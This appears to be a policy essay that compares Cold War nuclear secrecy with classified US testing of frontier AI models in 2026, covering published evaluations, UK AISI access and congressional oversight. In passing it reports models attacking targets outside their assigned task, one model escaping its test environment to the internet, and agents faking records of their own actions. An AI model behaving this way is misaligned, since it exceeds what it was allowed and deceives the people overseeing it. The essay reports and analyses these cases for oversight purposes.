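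The best-known document is a memo that Colonel O. G. Haywood of the AEC signed on April 17, 1947. Deseret News' *Fear of suits, bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994) reported on the memo when the committee released it. Haywood wanted staff to classify as secret any document on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits", and he did not mention the Soviet Union or the bomb.

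The notes to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments' *ACHRE Report* describe AEC insurance and public relations staff reviewing medical papers before release, a practice that continued until at least April 1949. In February 1948 the insurance staff worried that one paper on radiation and metals "might arouse some claim consciousness" among former employees, although they did not predict real harm from publishing it. An AEC medical adviser proposed leaving biological documents unclassified only if, among other things, they would not cause "mass hysteria". The committee found that the AEC was meanwhile saying in public that secrecy in science should cover only national security.

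The committee allowed that some officials may honestly have believed that a public outcry would weaken the weapons program, and that bad publicity therefore threatened national security. But an official who believes this can classify almost any embarrassment in good faith.

Secrecy did not stop the AEC's leaders from seeing the ethical problem and acting on it. By 1955, the AEC's medical advisers reported that less than 5% of its medical research program was classified. But the patients and their families, who needed the information, did not get it. According to the American Institute of Physics, the committee recommended that the government compensate people whose participation it had deliberately hidden to avoid liability or embarrassment.

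Today's classification order forbids classifying information to hide embarrassment or lawbreaking, so Haywood could not lawfully send his memo now. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments also found that some of the basic rules separating public from secret information were themselves secret, so outsiders couldn't tell whether officials were breaking a sensible rule or following a bad one. This finding applies more directly to AI testing, because the White House has not published its testing framework and outsiders are in the same position.

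### A committee with full access

Nuclear secrecy came with strong congressional oversight, at least on paper. The 1946 Act created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine senators and nine representatives, and required the AEC to keep it "fully and currently informed". Members' seats in effect gave them clearances, and the committee could write legislation, which joint committees usually cannot. Executive Order 14409 gives no committee comparable access or powers.

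Critics say that the Joint Committee became an advocate for the industry it oversaw. Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal made the most detailed case in their 1963 book *Government of the Atom*. They described a committee so close to the AEC that it acted more as a partner in making policy than as an overseer. Other members of Congress lacked the information to challenge the committee, which by Wellock's account had a near monopoly over nuclear matters there until about 1970. People also moved between the committee and the AEC. Ramey, the commissioner who resisted a study of accident consequences, had worked for the committee. In September 1973, almost a year before his study had a draft, Rasmussen told the committee that he expected results "fairly favorable" to nuclear power, and Representative Craig Hosmer was delighted.

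The record is more mixed than the critics suggest. In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) withheld a report in which its own safety advisers questioned the safety of a planned reactor near Detroit. Leaders of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy objected, and in 1957 Congress required the AEC to publish such reports. The committee had also asked for the 1957 study of reactor accidents and its 1964 update, which proved very inconvenient for the industry. By 1972 some of the committee's own members wanted to break up the AEC. Congress abolished the committee in 1977.

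Secrecy was probably not the main reason for the committee's enthusiasm, since committees often come to favor the industries they oversee even when nothing is classified. But secrecy made the problem harder to fix, because rivals in Congress and outside experts had no independent way to check what the committee told them. Full access for a few people therefore seems a weak substitute for publication, especially when those people want the technology to succeed.

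### The Moynihan Commission

In 1994 Congress set up a bipartisan commission on government secrecy, chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a New York Democrat. It examined the whole classification system, not only nuclear secrets, and issued a unanimous report in March 1997.

The Moynihan Commission concluded that officials classified too much and too often used secrecy to keep the public from understanding how they made policy. It treated secrecy as a form of regulation, except that the public cannot see what the rules cover. About two million officials and another million people in industry could classify information, mostly by carrying markings forward from earlier documents. The commission thought that this weakened the protection of real secrets, because people stop respecting markings that appear on everything. It recommended a law limiting classification to information with a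 demonstrable need for protection. Congress did not pass one, so the system still rests on a president's order.

Moynihan also argued that secrecy misled the government itself. In the 1940s, Army codebreakers read Soviet cables that exposed spies in Washington. He believed the Army had kept this from President Truman, who continued to treat the spy accusations as mostly politics. Historians disagree about how much Truman knew.

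In the same year, the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board's *Responsible Openness* gave the Energy Department a narrower warning that decades of secrecy had made the public and its elected representatives suspicious of the department and had made its work harder. People who had been misled before assumed that the department was still hiding things, so the panel did not need to show that it was.

### What nuclear secrecy achieved

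Nuclear secrecy may still have been worthwhile overall, because it was meant to keep other countries from getting the bomb, and there is some evidence that it helped. In 1940 American physicists withheld a paper by Louis Turner of Princeton on making plutonium in a reactor, along with the graphite measurement that might have helped German scientists. Quist thinks Turner's paper could have led Germany to an easier route to a bomb.

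Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first bomb the Soviet Union tested, in 1949, was nearly a copy. Historians commonly estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two. If so, perfect secrecy would have delayed a large state with excellent physicists by about as long. It might have delayed a weaker state for longer. Pakistan's enrichment program, for example, depended heavily on centrifuge designs that A. Q. Khan took from a Dutch company in the 1970s.

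Officials were also poor judges of how well they kept secrets. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Garwin on Strategic Security Challenges to the US* (2017), the secret official history of the Manhattan Project, written in 1944, claimed that quick action had prevented the loss of any substantial information. Soviet agents had in fact thoroughly penetrated the project.

A government experiment provides the best evidence that design secrets protect less than people assume. In the mid-1960s, the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources. After only a few person-years of work, they produced a design the laboratory considered credible. They did not have to obtain any plutonium, which is harder than designing the bomb.

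Five countries had hydrogen bombs when Warren ruled in the *Progressive* case. Since then, only India and North Korea have publicly claimed to have tested one, and many experts doubt India's claim. So Morland's article did not set off a visible rush to build them, although nobody can know whether it saved some weapons program a few months.

Nuclear secrecy also loosened considerably after President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech in December 1953. The 1946 Act had let the AEC release data only if that would not "adversely affect" security. The 1954 Act changed the test to whether release posed an "undue risk", which left room to weigh benefits. It also named "public understanding" as a reason to spread information and required a continuous review of what could be released. From 1955 companies could get permits to use some Restricted Data for civilian business, and the AEC introduced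 a limited clearance for less sensitive material. Quist credits these changes with eventually releasing much atomic energy information to the public.

The loosening carried a risk, since a country with a reactor can make plutonium. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test with a Canadian reactor and American heavy water. But India mainly needed equipment and material from abroad, which secrecy does not control. The period after 1953 suggests that a government can release a great deal about a dangerous technology if it tightly controls the few details and materials that matter most.

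### How AI differs

The comparison with AI is weakest on where the knowledge comes from. Almost all knowledge of bomb design began inside a government project, so officials only had to protect information they already held. Companies and universities produce most knowledge about frontier models, and much of it is already public. Since ordinary classification does not cover work outside the government's control, Congress would have to pass something like the Atomic Energy Act to make AI research secret from the moment it is created.

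Materials matter just as much. A country that learned every secret in Morland's article would still have needed plutonium or enriched uranium and a large industry, so a failure of secrecy was rarely a disaster by itself. Advanced chips play a similar part in training a model, and Mark and Scher compare chips to fissile material and new algorithms to nuclear science. But someone who steals a finished model's weights doesn't have to train it, and running it takes far less hardware than training it would. A leak of weights is therefore more like the theft of a finished bomb than of a blueprint, while a leaked test score provides neither a working model nor instructions for building one.

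Another difference is that a model loses its lead in months, while the basic design of the hydrogen bomb stayed valuable for decades. Most reasons for keeping a particular model's results secret should therefore expire quickly, and an eight-year delay like the one over the reactor update would be very hard to justify.

Free-speech law is also a bigger obstacle to secrecy for AI than for nuclear weapons. Warren relied heavily on the Atomic Energy Act, although he said he could have stopped Morland's article without it. His ruling was a trial judge's preliminary order that no higher court reviewed, so it would not bind a court in an AI case. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They cite the case of Daniel Bernstein, who wrote an encryption program in the 1990s and challenged a rule that he needed a license to publish it. A district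 court agreed that his code was speech, but its ruling does not bind other courts, and the case never reached the Supreme Court.

That protection helps people who have information and want to publish it, but it gives nobody a right to see what an agency or a company keeps secret. No court order silenced the AEC's doctors in 1947, and the patients still did not find out. An outside evaluator who signs a nondisclosure agreement to get access to a model has mostly given up the protection.

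## What independent researchers and foreign institutes can still find out

CAISI published two more model assessments in July 2026, both of Chinese models, after officials had told it to stop. The instruction may have covered only American models, or officials may have made exceptions. Either way, outsiders can still learn a fair amount, though much more about Chinese models than American ones.

### What the US center has published

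The table lists the center's public evaluations of particular models, including those from its time as the US AI Safety Institute.

| Published | Models | What the public received |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2024 | Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Joint report with UK AISI, after the model's release |
| December 2024 | OpenAI's o1 | Joint report with UK AISI, after the model's release |
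| September 30, 2025 | DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Comparison with four American models on 19 benchmarks |
| December 12, 2025 | Probably Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking | Evaluation that included a test for Chinese Communist Party talking points |
| May 1, 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Scores on nine benchmarks and an estimate of how far it trailed American models |
| July 17, 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | 21-page report on abilities, safeguards and security |
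| July 23, 2026 | Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 | Joint assessment with UK AISI, on cyber abilities only |

Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* also counts five reports on Chinese models since January 2025. The center last devoted a report to an American model in December 2024, eighteen months before Executive Order 14409, so its published reports had narrowed to Chinese models long before anyone ordered a halt.

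Even the reports on Chinese models came out slowly at first. In the Just Security article, a former official who led AI diplomacy at the State Department describes seeing the center test DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025. The results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months because its leaders could not decide what to do with them. This is one person's account, but it is consistent with the first DeepSeek report appearing that September.

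The reports have also lost some content. In December 2025 CAISI (2025) used an expanded set of questions to score how often models agreed with Communist Party talking points. The three reports from 2026 contain no such scores. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained about the omission in an August letter to the Commerce Secretary, noting that the administration's own AI Action Plan had told the center to publish such findings "as appropriate" (Khanna, 2026). The scores were already missing from the DeepSeek V4 report on May 1, so the June instruction cannot fully explain their absence.

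After July the center kept publishing about testing methods. In October Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, released a chemistry benchmark built with the center. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale put its 600 questions to about 30 frontier models. The models answered about half correctly on average, and the best reached about 67%. Even when a model recognized that a question could serve a harmful purpose, it usually answered. Scale kept the questions private so that developers could not train on them. In November the center, by then called CAISSI, asked for public comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft about measuring how much a model adds to what a person could already do.

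The center's stated mandate would allow more than this. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center is supposed to lead "unclassified evaluations" of abilities that may threaten national security and assess both American and adversary systems.

CAISI's reports on Chinese models still include American models for comparison. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes results from ExploitBench, a public Carnegie Mellon University test of how powerful an attack a model can build from a known flaw in the engine that runs code inside Chrome. Anthropic's Mythos Preview earned 57.2% of the available points, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 40.7%, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 38.1% and GLM-5.2 21.4%. CAISI ran the American models with their system-level safeguards off, the filters that developers put around a model to block dangerous requests.

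So about six weeks after the order called for a classified cyber benchmark, the US government published cyber scores for American frontier models with their outer filters removed. It did not publish a threshold, so a reader can't tell whether officials find 57% alarming. But unless nobody checked, somebody in the administration judged that an overall cyber score was safe to release, and that makes it harder to argue that such scores are dangerous in general. (The classified tasks may of course be much closer to real operations.)

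### What readers can check in the DeepSeek reports

The September 2025 evaluation compared the three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. The American models did better on nearly every benchmark, with the widest gaps in software engineering and cybersecurity. In NIST's announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said, "The report is clear that American AI dominates." Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* adds that DeepSeek's models cost more to use, repeated inaccurate Communist Party narratives four times as often, and were far easier to hijack with instructions that an attacker had planted in the material they read.

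The center's full report on DeepSeek described the benchmarks, the censorship test and how the center limited the amount of text each model could process, and the center still refers readers to those sections. DeepSeek's weights are free to download, so an outside laboratory could check the results by rerunning the public tests. Critics could also question how much some of the findings matter. A test of safeguards, for example, is of little use for judging a model whose users can run their own copy and remove the safeguards, a limit the center acknowledged in its GLM-5.2 report.

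The May 2026 evaluation led to an open disagreement with the developer. According to DeepSeek's own figures, V4 was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old, while CAISI (2026) rated it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old.

The center got its estimate by treating models like students and benchmark tasks like exam questions. It assumes that a model of ability $\theta$ solves a task of difficulty $\delta$ with probability

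$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\delta)}}$$

and finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. It then converts ability to a scale on which 200 points roughly triple the odds of success. Opus 4.6 scored 999 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so a task that Opus 4.6 solves half the time is one that V4 solves about a quarter of the time.

The center published the score for each benchmark, so readers can see where the gap comes from. DeepSeek V4 narrowly beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks and on one of the two science benchmarks. It trailed by 14 points on the cyber benchmark, 16 on PortBench (in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language) and 17 on a test of abstract reasoning.

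DeepSeek could object that it can't rerun PortBench or the abstract-reasoning test, because neither is public, and that the center estimated V4's cyber score from a subset of the tasks. The center gave its five subject areas equal weight, so one cyber benchmark counts as much as the three mathematics benchmarks together. The center replies that models can't have memorized unpublished tests, and that it chose its benchmarks before it saw any results. The reply seems stronger, but readers can judge this only because the center published its weights, method and footnotes.

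Readers can also catch smaller problems. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in the July 17 report and 24% in the Kimi K3 assessment six days later. The first report gave a standard error of 0.9 points, and if the second figure was about as precise, a gap that large would arise by chance only about one time in 25. A change in the set-up is more likely. The center disclosed that one such change, leaving out a special prompt from Z.ai, lowered GLM-5.2's mathematics scores by 5% to 10%.

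### What UK AISI publishes about American models

According to Just Security, UK AISI had published assessments only of American systems until 2026. Recent government findings focused on American models therefore come mostly from Britain.

UK AISI's best-known cyber test is a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". A model starts with a foothold in the network and must complete a 32-step attack across about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In April 2026 UK AISI reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had finished the attack in three of ten attempts. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that by July the two strongest models had finished it in six and seven of ten attempts. Kimi K3 finished once in ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11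 for GLM-5.2.

Readers can use the published counts to check how solid these comparisons are. If Kimi K3 were really as good as the model that finished six times, the seven successes would be scattered at random over the 20 attempts, and the chance that Kimi K3 got at most one of them would be

$$\frac{\binom{10}{0}\binom{10}{7}+\binom{10}{1}\binom{10}{6}}{\binom{20}{7}}=\frac{2{,}220}{77{,}520}\approx 0.03$$

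So Kimi K3 is probably weaker, as UK AISI and CAISI concluded. The same calculation gives about 9% for the rise from three successes in April to seven in July. That alone is only modest evidence that the best models improved.

The assessment also listed the ways the network is easier to attack than a real one. Nobody defends it, the attacker faces no penalty for setting off an alarm, and its designers built in a path to the end. UK AISI and CAISI concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable" company systems if someone gave it initial access.

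UK AISI also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. On September 28 it reported that a version without OpenAI's cyber filters attacked simulated targets outside its assigned task in just under 30% of runs, by tampering with software that those targets relied on. An earlier OpenAI model did so in about 6% of runs. The US government has published nothing about its own review of Astra. The American benchmark may not measure unprompted attacks like these, since the order calls for a test of what models can do.

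UK AISI does not publish the "highly sensitive information about specific paths to harm and about threat actors" that it says is often needed to work out how a model could contribute to real harm. Some of its benchmarks are private, and the simulated network seems to be one of them. It has also run pre-release tests that it did not report in detail.

UK AISI publishes very little about thresholds. The Kimi K3 assessment only ranks the model against others, so readers learn that Kimi K3 is well behind the leaders but not whether it is dangerous enough to worry about. UK AISI thinks the science is too young for anyone to certify a model as safe. Of the seven parts of an evaluation, Britain publishes the scores, much of the method, who took part and the fact that the test took place. It keeps some tasks private and publishes little about the threshold or the decision.

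The Kimi K3 assessment came out one week after the model's release and four days before Moonshot planned to let anyone download the weights. Unlike the 2024 reports, it could at least have warned potential users in time. But quick testing is less reliable. UK AISI describes the lightest of its three testing tiers, which takes one to two weeks including the report, as having low accuracy and giving low confidence that testers have found the model's full ability. The way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 also limited the testers to a few cyber evaluations.

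Britain's record shows that a security agency can quickly publish summary results on named models. It also suggests that developers will tolerate this, since OpenAI gave UK AISI early access to Astra after years of such reports. The record is much weaker evidence about whether publication does harm, because UK AISI chooses what to publish. If it chooses well, its reports will do no harm, but that wouldn't show what would happen if it published the rest.

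The Kimi K3 assessment is a fairly hard case because it publicly reported that a model anyone would soon be able to download could sometimes complete a network attack, and that its safeguards had not stopped it from trying. Few summaries could be more useful to an attacker. But it would be hard to tell whether the assessment led an attacker to choose Kimi K3, since the attacker would have no reason to say so and many other people were praising the model at the time. Nobody has published a count of attacks that resulted from published test results, and it isn't obvious how anyone would make one.

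Governments may also find it easier to publish results about other countries' companies. Britain has published mostly about American models, and the United States mostly about Chinese ones. The two joint reports of 2024 show that the US government could once publish results about American companies too, although both came out under a different administration and neither covered a model that could finish a 32-step attack.

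### The September 2026 limits on sharing

UK AISI depends on companies to let it test unreleased models, and in September 2026 that access became less certain.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on September 1. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, UK AISI did not get to test it beforehand, the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed the lack of access in a letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee on business and trade. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US" had the model, so Anthropic had not singled out the institute. He also wrote that the institute had tested Astra before release.

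Later that month Politico, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI their newest models until the US government had tested them. The companies had just launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A senior US official told Politico that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". The official said the government wanted to review the models and secure American systems before partners got them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment, and neither Anthropic nor the White House responded immediately.

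The request is fairly well supported because an unnamed official on each side of the Atlantic has acknowledged it. The evidence linking it to Mythos 5.1 is weaker. Mint wrote that Anthropic appeared to have followed the request, but Anthropic gave the institute no explanation. The June export controls could also have made the company cautious about sharing models abroad.

The official's description of the policy also needs some interpretation, because UK AISI did test Astra before its release. Perhaps American testers went first. Going second can still greatly limit what a tester can do. If the US government uses the full 30 days that the order allows and the company releases the model soon afterwards, a second government might get a few days, enough for the lightest kind of test, or might not get the model until customers have it.

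Washington appears to have dropped the request within about three weeks. The Telegraph reported the reversal on October 11, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, though neither the administration nor the companies immediately commented. The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would keep its early access. He told Bloomberg that he was "very confident" about testing the latest models but that Britain had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

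UK AISI, the public's main independent government source on American models, can do this work only as long as Washington doesn't object. Companies share models with the institute voluntarily, and the September request seems to have been voluntary too, with nothing in writing that a British or American court could review. Even with access, the institute may not know how its results compare with the American threshold. Axios noted in August that American allies outside the process would have to guess about the framework like everyone else.

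### What a researcher without a clearance can do

For open-weight models, an academic can do most of the testing that the US government does. The center had no special access to GLM-5.2. It downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran the model on its own cloud servers. Eight of the nine benchmarks it used to measure ability are public, and UK AISI gives away Inspect, the testing software the center used for several of them. A university laboratory could repeat most of the report. It could also go further by training away GLM-5.2's built-in refusals, which the center left in place.

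Outsiders have already found things missing from the official reports. In August a security researcher reported that Kimi K3 had escaped its test environment during third-party testing and reached the open internet. Khanna cited the researcher's report in his letter alongside the joint government assessment, which had not mentioned such behavior.

Running a long test on a model costs relatively little. UK AISI let each model process up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt on its simulated network. At the prices DeepSeek listed for V4 in May, that many tokens cost at most $348, so ten attempts would cost under $3,500. The network itself is more expensive, because experts had to design and build it.

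Closed models are much harder to study, because an academic can only test the version that customers get. Suppose that a model can solve a share $a$ of a set of hacking tasks, and that its filters block a share $b$ of them regardless of difficulty. The measured score is

$$s=(1-b)\,a$$

A model that could solve 57% of the tasks but whose filters block 90% of them would score about 6%, and a weak model with no filters might score the same. The score alone would not be enough to tell them apart, although only the first would become very dangerous if someone found a way around its filters. The center avoided this problem in July by testing versions of the American models without the filters, which outsiders cannot do.

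An academic who wants to know what an unfiltered frontier model can do therefore has to wait for an open-weight model to catch up. The center estimates that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched the cyber abilities of Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months, and the overall ability of GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. It puts DeepSeek V4 eight months behind. These estimates are uncertain, and waiting helps only with questions about ability, because two models with the same score can behave differently when nobody is directing them.

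System cards fill some of the gap, since developers report tests on versions that outsiders can't get. But the DeepSeek V4 dispute shows how much a developer's choice of benchmarks can affect how advanced a model appears. DeepSeek's own figures made the model look about six months more advanced than the center's tests did, and a reader with only the developer's report would have had no reason to doubt them.

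Some questions about risk remain out of reach for a researcher who uses all of these methods:

- **Whether a model's weapons advice is correct.** The center's test of biology safeguards measures how readily and in how much detail a model answers sensitive questions, "not accuracy". Checking the answers can take secret knowledge or dangerous laboratory work.
- **What the strongest closed models can do today with their filters off.** An open-weight model gives an answer months later, for a different model.
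- **What companies' unreleased models can do.** No outsider can test a model that exists only inside a company unless the company agrees.
- **How a model would do against a defended network.** The simulated network has no defenders. Intelligence agencies know far more about how real defenses fail, and their tests may be more realistic.
- **Whether the US government's decisions are right.** This requires the threshold as well as the score.

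Waiting for open-weight models will not answer the last question. An academic who ran a much stronger successor to GLM-5.2 through every public cyber test in 2027 would learn roughly what the American models of late 2026 could do, but not which of them the NSA had designated or whether it had missed one.

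## What Congress, state legislators and records requests can obtain

Members of Congress can read classified reports that university researchers cannot, so supporters of secret testing can argue that lawmakers check the results on the public's behalf. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had full access to nuclear secrets and became an ally of the agency it supervised, which is one reason to doubt that argument. Whether it works for AI depends on who in Congress can read the results, what they can do afterwards, and whether anyone shows lawmakers the material that is unclassified but unpublished.

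### How Congress reads secrets

Election makes members of Congress eligible to see classified information without a clearance, though their aides need one. Members must still have a need to know, which agencies usually judge by committee assignment. The House and Senate intelligence committees oversee the NSA, and the armed services committees share the work because the NSA is part of the Defense Department. The two intelligence committees together include fewer than a tenth of the 535 voting members of Congress. Other members can ask to read the committees' files, but the committees can refuse.

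Executive Order 14409 therefore changed which congressional committees oversee AI testing. When the Commerce Department's center did most of the testing, the commerce and science committees could ask about it in open hearings. An NSA decision about a model goes first to committees that do most of their work in closed session.

Members of Congress learn secret information mainly from closed briefings and from documents that they read in a secure room and leave there. Congress also writes some secret material. The yearly intelligence bill, for example, comes with a classified annex that sets out budgets and instructions.

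AI evaluations are hard to check through briefings. A member of Congress who hears that a model "passed" has to know which questions to ask about the test. Unless a cleared aide who knows statistics is in the room, the only people who can explain the answers work for the agency that ran the test. The committees could fix this by hiring such an aide.

Members also can't repeat the classified information they hear. House members swear an oath not to disclose it, and the Senate can expel a senator who does. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in Congress, but few have used that protection to disclose classified information. Senator Mike Gravel, who had trouble getting the AEC's reactor study, did so in 1971 when he read from the Pentagon Papers at a subcommittee hearing.

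Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat on the intelligence committee, is the best-known example of a member of Congress who knew about a secret government practice but could not disclose it. In May 2011 he warned the Senate that Americans would be "stunned" and "angry" when they found out how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, a surveillance law, but he could not say what the interpretation was. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents showing that the agency was collecting records of nearly all Americans' phone calls. Congress banned the practice in 2015, four years after Wyden's warning and only after the leak.

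A member who learned that the NSA had missed a dangerous model would be in much the same position. The member could press the agency in private or try to hold up its funding, but could not warn a hospital.

An intelligence committee can vote to release a secret, but how quickly it comes out depends heavily on the president. In January 2018 the House committee voted to release a four-page Republican memo about FBI surveillance of a former Trump campaign adviser. President Trump wanted it released, and it was public within four days. In April 2014 the Senate committee voted to release the summary of its report on the CIA's interrogation program. President Obama supported release in principle, but the committee spent eight months arguing with the executive branch about what to black out. Neither committee seems to have ever published a secret over a president's formal objection.

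### Letters to the administration

On August 3, 2026, Democratic senators Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly wrote to senior officials. Warner was the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, and Gillibrand and Kelly were also members. Those three could expect better access to the NSA's secrets than almost anyone else in Congress, but the senators still asked for an unclassified answer.

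Senate Democrats wanted to know how officials decide that a model is a national security risk, which agencies make that decision, whether independent experts take part, and how a developer can appeal or fix the problem, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*. Their main argument was that unpredictable restrictions based on a "black-box" process would push customers toward Chinese models, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. They also said that a proper review process needs a law behind it.

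The senators asked for a reply within 30 days. If the administration sent one, it does not seem to be public. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that Democrats were still pressing for the framework on October 6. Officials had no legal duty to answer, since only a committee or a full chamber can compel the executive branch to produce information, and Republicans ran every committee.

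Other letters were bipartisan but asked for less. In October Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, urged Clayton and Kratsios to take a comprehensive approach to AI safety and AI-driven cyber threats, according to the committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*.

On September 15, ten House members from both parties wrote to House leaders asking for quick action on AI safeguards. Their letter relied on METR and Redwood Research's published review of the Hugging Face attack. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards* reports that the review found agents had faked records of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts examined, though on a small scale. They could quote that figure to colleagues and voters. If the NSA had found the same thing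 and classified it, the members could not have put it in the letter even if they had known.

### The Gottheimer–Lawler bill

Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10. It would replace the voluntary arrangement with a mandatory one, as MeriTalk describes it:

- The Commerce Department would write the regulations, in coordination with the Defense Department, the NSA and others.
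- Before releasing or substantially modifying a covered model, a developer would give the NSA access to it, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans.
- The NSA would have 30 days to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and could get 30 more.
- The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead.

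The bill would probably improve the tests. Its sixty days are about 43 business days, roughly twice what the European code of practice treats as adequate for most evaluations. The bill would also extend the reviews to biology and chemistry.

It would do much less for public knowledge. MeriTalk's account mentions no duty to publish the NSA's findings. Agencies generally must publish regulations before enforcing them, so outsiders would probably learn which models the law covers and what developers must hand over. But the statute that protects the NSA's activities from records requests would still apply to the reviews.

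Under the deadline, a covered model could go on sale either because it had satisfied the NSA or because time had run out before the review was finished. Without a published decision, customers and other outsiders could not tell which. Publishing whether the NSA had finished reviewing each model would solve this without revealing a score.

The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Intelligence Committee. If both chambers don't pass it before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will expire and Gottheimer would have to introduce it again.

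### What the new majorities can do

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. From January they will chair the committees and be able to issue subpoenas, which the five senators could not do in August.

It is much less clear that anyone will subpoena the testing framework. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), Lau, Frame and colleagues report that lawmakers have promised oversight of AI companies, chip exports, data centers, surveillance and ties between the White House and industry. Democrats and outside groups have also named AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents as a subject for oversight. The framework would fit several of these subjects, but no incoming chair seems to have singled it out. Jensen Huang's brief departure from Nvidia was taking up much of the attention.

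Democrats also disagree about who should do the work. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, declined to rule out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming chairs lobbied against it to protect their committees' jurisdiction. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee on AI but lost the leadership race to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a public position on it. A single committee could follow a model from the Commerce Department to the NSA to the White House, but it might also become as close to its subject as the atomic energy committee did.

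A congressional committee that wants the framework has a fairly strong legal position. Under FOIA, agencies cannot use the law's exemptions to withhold information from Congress, although the Justice Department reads this as covering committees and not members who write on their own. The president could still claim executive privilege, which protects confidential advice to him. Fighting such a claim is slow. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019, and he testified in June 2021. After a similar delay, a framework written in July 2026 would be out of date.

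Congress could instead pass a law requiring publication. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Democrats would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. It would be easier to put the requirement into a bill the president wants to sign, such as the one that funds the NSA.

The plans announced so far mostly concern what developers must disclose. Cantwell, who chaired the Commerce Committee until 2025 and is well placed to lead it again, proposed in October that NIST write safety standards, that government and independent experts test models continuously, and that developers disclose serious risks and incidents (MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*). MeriTalk's summary does not specify whether the public or only officials would see those disclosures. Representative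 Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is reworking a bill so that it expands incident reporting and requires disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, according to Lau and colleagues.

Congress can also investigate without a subpoena through the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for lawmakers. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, criticized the order for giving the GAO no role, but the GAO doesn't need the order's permission because it works under its own statutes and has staff with security clearances. It often writes a classified report for lawmakers and a public version. An audit could take a year, and agencies can dispute the GAO's access to intelligence work, but it would probably be the easiest way to get a trained outsider to look at the thresholds.

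### The Protect Democracy case

Anyone can file a records request, so the FOIA suit over the framework is the best available test of what a member of the public can obtain under the law. On August 7, 2026, Protect Democracy, a nonpartisan nonprofit, sent requests to ONCD, the Treasury, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls.

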